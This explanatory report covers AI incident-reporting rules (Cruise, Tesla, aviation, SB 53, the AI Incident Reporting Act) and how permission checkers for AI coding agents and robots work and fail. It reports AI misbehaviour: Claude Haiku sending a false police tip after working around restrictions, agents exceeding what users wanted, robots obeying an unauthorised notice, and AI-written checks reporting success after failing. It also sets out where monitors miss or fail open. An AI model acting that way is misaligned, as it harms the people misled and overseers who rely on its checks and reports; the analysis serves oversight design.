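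It's also unclear how calculated Cruise's silence about the dragging was. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators, although two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, unlike the prosecutors, so the later admission deserves more weight, at least for the written report.

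Cruise's reporting was also disorganized. Its leaders had given a paralegal the main responsibility for the reports to NHTSA, with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Cruise said in its summary that 12 people, including its chief executive, had left since the crash. A penalty for bad reporting may have most of its effect long before an accident, by giving a company a reason to put somebody senior in charge of reports.

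### The federal crash-reporting order and Tesla

Cruise's written reports were due under an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The order covers serious crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five.

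The five-day limit applies if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For self-driving cars, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by investigating slowly.

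NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. That is a good reason for the change, since a shorter deadline helps only if someone will act on the report when it arrives.

NHTSA also dropped a rule that companies with no new crashes or updates had to confirm this every month. Dropping such a rule seems harder to justify for AI. If a "nothing to report" form were required, a company hiding an incident would have to either skip the form, which the overseer would notice, or sign a false statement. The form would be a small burden for the handful of frontier labs.

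A company may also fail to report incidents because it doesn't know about them, which is what Tesla says happened to it. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency said the delays came from a data-collection problem, which Tesla said it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that may have been late and asks Tesla to explain each one by November 6, 2025. No finding or penalty appears to have followed so far.

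NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If 120 reports were each three months late, the daily penalties would total about $301 million, so the cap would apply. Cruise's two faulty reports went uncorrected for 31 and 23 days, which would come to about $1.5 million at today's maximum rate. Cruise paid almost exactly that amount, which suggests how the rate might work in practice, although the consent order doesn't explain how the parties chose the figure.

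NHTSA could spot Tesla's delays because each late report gave the date of the crash. It could not detect unreported crashes this way, so it also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints and warranty claims. An overseer of AI systems could similarly check for unreported incidents using reports from cloud companies, business customers and people whose systems an AI agent has disturbed.

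### What pilots get for reporting

American aviation regulators give people an incentive to report their own mistakes. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, a pilot who has broken a rule can send a report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names, studies the report for hazards and sends back a dated receipt. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation some other way, it may still put the violation on record, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the pilot reported within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

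The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or conduct that shows the pilot isn't competent or qualified to fly. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

In the model, the pilot's R is below zero, because a report takes only a few minutes and protects the pilot if the FAA finds out. That protection is more valuable when discovery is more likely, so enforcement adds to the pilot's incentive to report.

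NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports since 1976. That total doesn't show how many it would have received without offering protection from punishment, since many pilots report hazards they wouldn't have been punished for. Who receives the reports also seems to matter. The FAA started its own protected scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could ground them, so NASA took over the next year.

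In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported an incident within 72 hours, kept their reports confidential and made it an offence not to report. It excluded accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. In the first year, Denmark's air traffic control company received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before.

Most of that increase came from kinds of incident that controllers hadn't been reporting at all. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, and this roughly threefold rise is the fairer measure. The protection and the new penalty for not reporting began at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the rise is encouraging evidence for using them together.

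Pilots have a stronger personal incentive to report hazards than AI executives do, because a pilot may die in a crash caused by a hidden hazard, while an executive may receive a bonus before anyone notices one. The FAA has a separate program for airlines, which have to report a violation before the agency discovers it, stop it immediately and carry out a lasting fix. This program is a closer model for AI companies, both in its terms and in how it has failed.

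### AI duties now in force or proposed

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No high-risk systems covered until December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
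| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | 72 hours |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 covers four kinds of *critical safety incident*: theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is similar.

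Under these terms, a developer can have an alarming accident without having to report it. California viewed the July break-in at Hugging Face as such a case.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It could apply to a hiring tool that discriminates. The regulator has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall if the risk is serious. A quick response is good for the public, but it also gives a provider a reason to hesitate before deciding that its tool probably caused the harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

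*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers for a report require no harm, and that an earlier proposal allowed 15 days to report.

No official count of reports under SB 53 is available yet. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027. A low number could mean that few incidents occurred, that the definition of an incident is narrow or that many went unreported, and the summary alone won't show which.

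### Protection in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill comes closest to the aviation bargain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Moran says he wants the government to have the information it needs "to act quickly", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

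The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers models that try to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access, as well as stolen weights and certain dangerous capabilities. It also covers near misses, where only luck prevented a serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. The bill exempts behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, provided the model isn't in production and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in use.

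Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. Anyone could still hold the developer liable using evidence obtained independently.

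A developer that breaks the duty could owe up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, as in the earlier example, the expected penalty for hiding an incident at the maximum rate exceeds the cost of a $5 million shutdown after nine days.

But a daily penalty also discourages a company that has already missed the deadline from reporting late. After 30 days, it could owe $60 million if it confesses, while it still has a 70% chance of escaping a penalty if it says nothing. The Commerce Secretary must already consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting a penalty, but it would be better to promise a large fixed discount to any company that comes forward before the government contacts it.

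Another weakness of the bill is that its reporting period starts only when the developer knows of an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred, whereas NHTSA's starts with an unverified allegation. A developer that rarely checks its logs would therefore have fewer incidents to report. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to monitor their models and to treat a credible outside complaint as notice of an incident.

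### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

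No incident-reporting duty in the table seems to have applied. SB 53's probably didn't, because the tip caused no death or injury and the model wasn't deceiving Anthropic to get around its controls in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law hadn't taken effect. Article 73 applies to incidents in the EU and doesn't yet cover any high-risk systems.

The AI Incident Reporting Act might not have helped even if it had been law. It would have covered the tip only if the Secretary had designated Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as posing significant risks, and if the tip came from an attempt to get around safeguards or otherwise undermine human control. Anthropic said that in most of the cases it disclosed, Claude had worked around a restriction, so a report might have been due. But the seven-day reporting period would have started when Anthropic had reason to believe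 this had happened, and part of the two-month delay came before anyone noticed.

A national regulator probably doesn't need an urgent report about every bad web form. The Philadelphia police did need to know, because a detective could have wasted days on the tip. A modest rule requiring developers to warn any organisation their models have misled or disrupted, perhaps within 72 hours of discovery, would cover cases like this. Developers could also include these cases in a monthly report so that the regulator would see patterns across cases that look trivial one at a time.

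Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restricted the activity that had caused the problem without affecting the public's use of Claude. If regulators usually responded this way, developers would have less to fear from reporting incidents.

### Protecting the report without protecting the danger

A law could exempt companies from fines for incidents they report promptly, heavily penalize hiding incidents, and require a system to stop only if there is evidence of danger. A late report by itself would lead to a fine and an inspection, and the inspectors would decide whether the system had to stop.

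This should work well for minor incidents, which are most of them, but less well for the worst ones. Suppose a report would cost a company $0.2 million and a stop would cost it $5 million. With q at 0.3 and S at $1 million, the company will report only if it thinks the chance of a stop is below 2%. A company that knows its system is dangerous will think the chance is much higher, and a regulator can't honestly promise to leave such a system running.

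For those incidents, the overseer has to rely on the penalty and on discovery. If the company is sure that a report would lead to a stop, the penalty has to be above $17 million when the chance of discovery is 30%, while $6 million is enough when the chance is 90%.

Reports from employees are the most promising way to raise that chance. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the briefings, and any of them could have told the DMV. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. A confidential channel run by a body with no power to punish, like the one NASA runs for pilots, might bring in more reports. Letting agencies share what they hear would also help, since the DMV found out about the dragging from another agency.

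Officials also need a narrow definition of danger. Moran's bill makes an exception for preventing "a risk" to national security or public safety, which an official could apply to almost any frontier model. After the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, developers would have reason to worry about that. Requiring a written finding of serious and imminent danger, with a quick appeal, would make the promise more believable.

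The main objection to protecting reports is that protection can shelter negligence. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through the agency's disclosure program for airlines, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. Those planes had made nearly 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying them. They made another 1,451 flights before Southwest inspected them and found cracks in six. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million, after two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress.

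The program's terms required Southwest to stop the violation at once, so the failure was mostly in how the FAA applied them. But a regulator that depends on a company's goodwill for information will find it hard to be strict with it. Having someone else receive the reports, or at least review what the regulator does with them, would reduce the problem.

Moran's bill would shelter more than the aviation system does, because it has no exclusion for deliberate conduct, repeated failures or fatal incidents. A developer could report the same fault five times, and officials couldn't use any of the reports to fine it for failing to fix the problem. Victims could sue on independent evidence, but most of it would be in the developer's own files, and victims might have to argue in court over which documents the developer had created only for the report.

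Congress could borrow the FAA's limits on protection for those who report their own incidents. A developer that reported a first, unintentional incident would not be fined, but it would lose this protection if it didn't fix the fault by an agreed date. Victims could still claim compensation and obtain the original logs. These limits would make some developers more reluctant to report. That risk is acceptable for incidents that have killed or injured someone, because hospitals, police or the victims' families will often reveal those incidents anyway.

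## Permission systems for AI agents

A permission system has to allow or block an AI agent's next step before the agent takes it, perhaps hundreds of times a day, whereas a regulator can follow up by phone after an incident report is late. No official sees most of these permission decisions, so the default determines nearly all of them.

Coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, show how permission systems work in practice. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

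### Deleting one file

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a folder, and the agent decides to delete an old spreadsheet of test results. The folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files added to it, but nobody added the spreadsheet, so there is no other copy.

Claude Code first checks the deletion against any rules that the programmer or their employer has written. It looks for a rule that blocks the action, then for one that requires a person's approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. A ban on deleting files therefore overrides a rule that allows everything.

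If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the programmer. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second AI model checks the action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, file reads and ordinary edits in the working folder mostly skip this check, but by default the checker blocks irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The instruction to "tidy up" doesn't name the spreadsheet, so the checker should block the action. The agent receives the reason and can try something safer, such as moving the file to another folder.

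Codex's default depends more on where the action takes place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a *sandbox*, a boundary enforced by the operating system, which normally lets the agent change files only in its working folder and blocks network access. Under the standard settings, Codex acts inside the sandbox without asking, so it could delete the spreadsheet immediately, but it needs approval to delete a file elsewhere.

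OpenAI recommends these settings for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders, presumably because version control lets a programmer undo most mistakes, though it wouldn't restore this spreadsheet. Claude Code's approach protects the file better, but only if an AI model judges the situation correctly, whereas the operating system can enforce Codex's boundary even when every model involved misjudges the situation.

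### When the check itself fails

The table compares what the two systems do when something is missing. The Codex entries are based on OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, and those on failed checks apply to Codex's optional automatic reviewer.

| What goes wrong | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the action | The checker usually decides | Runs it inside the sandbox; needs approval to go outside |
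| The login has expired | Renews it and tries the check once more | Presumably refuses, as after any failed review |
| The checker is unreachable or gives no usable answer | Usually refuses | Refuses |
| Nobody answers a request for approval | Usually waits; refuses after two minutes if the command would delete a critical folder | Waits |
| Nobody is there to ask | Refuses what needs a person's approval | With approval requests turned off, works within the sandbox |

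Both systems mostly fail closed, blocking actions when their own checker fails. This usually causes little disruption because the agent can try again a few seconds later, but longer refusals are more of a nuisance. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login made the checker refuse every action sent to it until someone renewed the login. Anthropic has since made the software renew the login automatically, which prevents these needless refusals without letting any unchecked action through.

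Neither company treats a missing answer as evidence of danger. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

Claude Code has a different default for checks that users add themselves. A user can write a *hook*, a small program that runs at a set point, such as before each command. According to Anthropic, if the hook crashes, takes too long or has a mistyped file name, the action usually continues to the ordinary permission checks. The user can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the action.

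Failing open by default makes sense for a hook that only tidies formatting. But a company might write a hook to keep agents away from customer records, mistype the hook's location and never notice that it hasn't run. The ordinary checks would still apply, but they wouldn't include the company's rule.

### How approval becomes automatic

Asking a person for approval seems safest because nothing happens until somebody agrees, but it works only if that person reads the request. Requests can come so often that people agree to them without thinking, a problem called *approval fatigue*.

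Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of carelessness is what users do when a request is dangerous.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them which behavior the study was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

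The human testers caught six commands that the checker missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only slightly, from 89% to 89.6%.

Programmers protecting their own files might do better than the testers, who had no work of their own at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the checker the default. Still, neither point easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%, and programmers also get tired in real work.

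People also change their settings to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some Codex users also give the agent full access or write rules that allow far too much.

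A strict permission rule can lead to lax oversight. If the software blocks every risky action until a person approves it, the person may start approving everything and eventually turn off the approval requests. Until then, an auditor would find human approval logged for every risky action and might conclude that oversight was excellent.

Users are more critical when asked to approve something larger. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

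### What the automatic checkers miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from an earlier test. The checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

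In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

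Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so it interrupts a person three times instead of 720.

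To compare a checker with a person, suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions that need a decision, and 10 of them are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's earlier test, the checker would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. A person who performed like the average tester would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. Someone who read every request carefully might catch all 10, but at 20 seconds per request this would take more than 55 hours.

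The 40 mistaken refusals do little harm because the agent usually continues by another route. If the checker ended the session each time, users would soon switch it off. But repeated refusals may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. After three in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a faulty update made hundreds of agents reach that limit at once, their questions could overwhelm a few supervisors, as requests from Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

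### Certificates that a browser can't check

Web browsers have dealt for decades with security checks that get no answer. A secure website presents a *certificate*, a signed file that proves its identity. If someone steals the matching secret key, the company that issued the certificate can cancel it early. Browsers traditionally checked with the issuer's server to see whether the certificate had been cancelled, and most opened the site anyway if the server didn't respond.

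A stricter rule would have made thousands of sites unreachable whenever an issuer's server broke down. It would also have caused trouble on hotel Wi-Fi, which often blocks other connections until the guest logs in.

But a criminal who can intercept a connection can often also block the question to the issuer. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome dropped most of these online checks that year. A fail-open default for agents is likewise much weaker when the person who would benefit from a failed check can cause the failure.

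Browsers now depend less on an immediate answer. Chrome and Firefox download information about canceled certificates in advance. Browser makers and certificate issuers also agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 days by March 2029. A stolen certificate will then expire within weeks, even if no browser receives notice that the issuer canceled it.

### Cloudflare's faulty file

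Cloudflare carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and helps them detect bots. On November 18, 2025, it sent its servers a bot-detection file with so many duplicate entries that the file exceeded a built-in limit. Its newer traffic software crashed, and visitors to many large websites got error pages for about three hours.

After the fault, Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marked them as probable bots. Websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away real people. Their rules had turned a missing answer into a refusal, so anyone choosing a default has to check how other systems will use the result.

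After another outage on December 5, Cloudflare said it was replacing this kind of hard failure in its critical systems. If a file is faulty, the software should log the error and revert to a version known to work, or let traffic through without a bot score. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Letting requests through when a check fails is reasonable for bot detection, since a few hours of extra bots usually do less harm than a few hours without a website. It would be a poor rule for an agent that can delete a customer database. If a faulty update caused the failure, returning to the last working version could suit both, unless the update was meant to withdraw a permission.

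### Robots that can't simply refuse

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that a person digitally sign a robot's task, including where it may go, what it may carry and when its permission ends. Software outside the AI model compares every action with the signed task, and a separate check covers physical safety. The robot acts only if both checks approve, but refusing an action may not leave it in a safe state.

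In one example, a robot has permission to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The AI model may propose the new destination, but only an authorised person can change the task. In 240 trials, two AI models followed unauthorised changes like this 109 times, and the software rejected all 109 resulting actions.

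That is a good result, but not a surprising one for software that checks each action against a fixed list. The rejections also don't show how often the software would block useful work. If the notice is genuine, the medicine will be late unless somebody signs a new task quickly.

A robot whose permission runs out in a hospital corridor shouldn't stay there blocking beds. Its designers could authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as braking, putting down a load or moving to the side. They should keep this list short, because the robot could take any action on it without current permission.

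An action that was safe when it began can also become dangerous. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps checking a robot while it works. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. It also detected 61.3% of the violations that arose later, while the comparison systems, which checked only beforehand, detected none. The rate at which robots carried on unsafely after conditions changed fell from 100% to 22.2%.

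Continuous checking helped, but it still missed more than a third of the later violations. Even when an alarm is correct, stopping immediately can be dangerous, for example if a robot arm freezes while holding something heavy above a person. The system therefore tried to return the robot to an acceptable state, and succeeded 90.7% of the time.

### Checks that report success after failing

A fail-closed default works only if the software can detect that a check has failed. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) calls this property *failure truthfulness*, meaning that a program's output accurately shows whether it succeeded. For example, a program that fails to save a record but returns "ok" lacks this property.

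Parris built a scanner for problems like this and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious problems per AI file, 1.8 times the 0.242 per human file. He suggests training may be partly responsible, because people tend to rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a wrong answer.

This evidence is tentative because Parris was testing his own tool, the files came from different projects, and some of the patterns the tool flags may be deliberate. The possibility still matters when an AI agent writes a permission check, because a check that returns "allowed" after any error is fail-open whatever the company's policy requires. Even Claude Code's setting for blocking an action after a failed hook wouldn't help, because the hook would report success.

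To test what happens when a permission check fails, a company can break the check on purpose. It can disconnect the server, let a test login expire or remove the hook's file, and then see whether the agent can still complete a harmless action that should need approval. It should repeat the test after every major update.

### Hospital overrides

Doctors sometimes urgently need patient records that the usual rules don't let them see. Many hospitals let them override the restriction if they give a reason and accept that somebody may review the decision later. This protects patients in an emergency, provided that overrides stay rare enough to review.

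In Norway, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff had used overrides to open the records of 54% of patients. The system allowed 99% of doctors to use overrides, and about half did. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that overrides were too common to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse.

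Most of these doctors were probably just doing their jobs. Patients move between wards and specialists, and access rules may not keep up. If so, a high rate of overrides is a sign that the rules fit the work badly. The same may be true when programmers keep telling an agent not to ask again.

If a hospital has 10,000 overrides a month and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 833 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Reviewing a random 5% sample would take 42 hours. If one employee had misused the override 20 times, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one misuse. The reviews would do little to deter misuse unless staff knew about them.

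### Comparing the designs

Permission systems can combine several ways of limiting harm without asking a person about everything. For the spreadsheet, they would work as follows:

| Design | What happens to the spreadsheet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse irreversible actions | The agent can't delete it permanently | Sometimes doing nothing is also irreversible |
| Allow reversible actions and log them | The agent moves it to a recovery folder for 30 days | Somebody has to notice a mistake in time |
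| Let permissions expire | The agent may delete files in this folder until 6 p.m. | The permission may outlast the reason for it |
| Limit overrides | The programmer can approve this one deletion | The programmer may not read the request |

Making an action reversible is usually better than asking permission for it. Moving a file to a recovery folder uses some storage space, but the programmer doesn't have to answer a question and can get the file back even if the checker makes a mistake. If the system can't record where it will put the file, it should refuse to move it, because the programmer might never find it.

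A system also has to define "irreversible" broadly. Copying a customer list to a public website deletes nothing, but the disclosure can't be undone once strangers have seen the list. Claude Code's checker has a category for sending code or secrets outside, and it should never approve actions in that category. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Instead of failing open or closed, a system can issue permissions that expire, so the agent can keep working without the checker for a limited time. Suppose a permission lasts eight hours and the agent renews it when four hours remain. The agent can then work through a checker outage of less than four hours. But if the programmer withdraws the permission during an outage, the agent might keep using it for almost eight hours. A one-hour permission renewed halfway through would limit that period to an hour, but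 work could stop after half an hour without the checker. The system could use the longer permission for reversible actions and require a fresh check for each irreversible one.

Overrides should be narrow. In Codex, a user can approve one refused action for one retry. The reviewer reviews the action again and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of decision. This is much safer than a "don't ask again" option, though it won't help if users approve every retry without looking.

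A company could also count overrides and use the total to improve its rules. If programmers override the same refusal 50 times a week and reviewers find no harm, the company should probably allow that action. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a similar approach to network access for its own staff. OpenAI allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks the ones it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

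Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use. Reviewers are more likely to read these approval requests carefully if they haven't already answered 50 about harmless commands that day.
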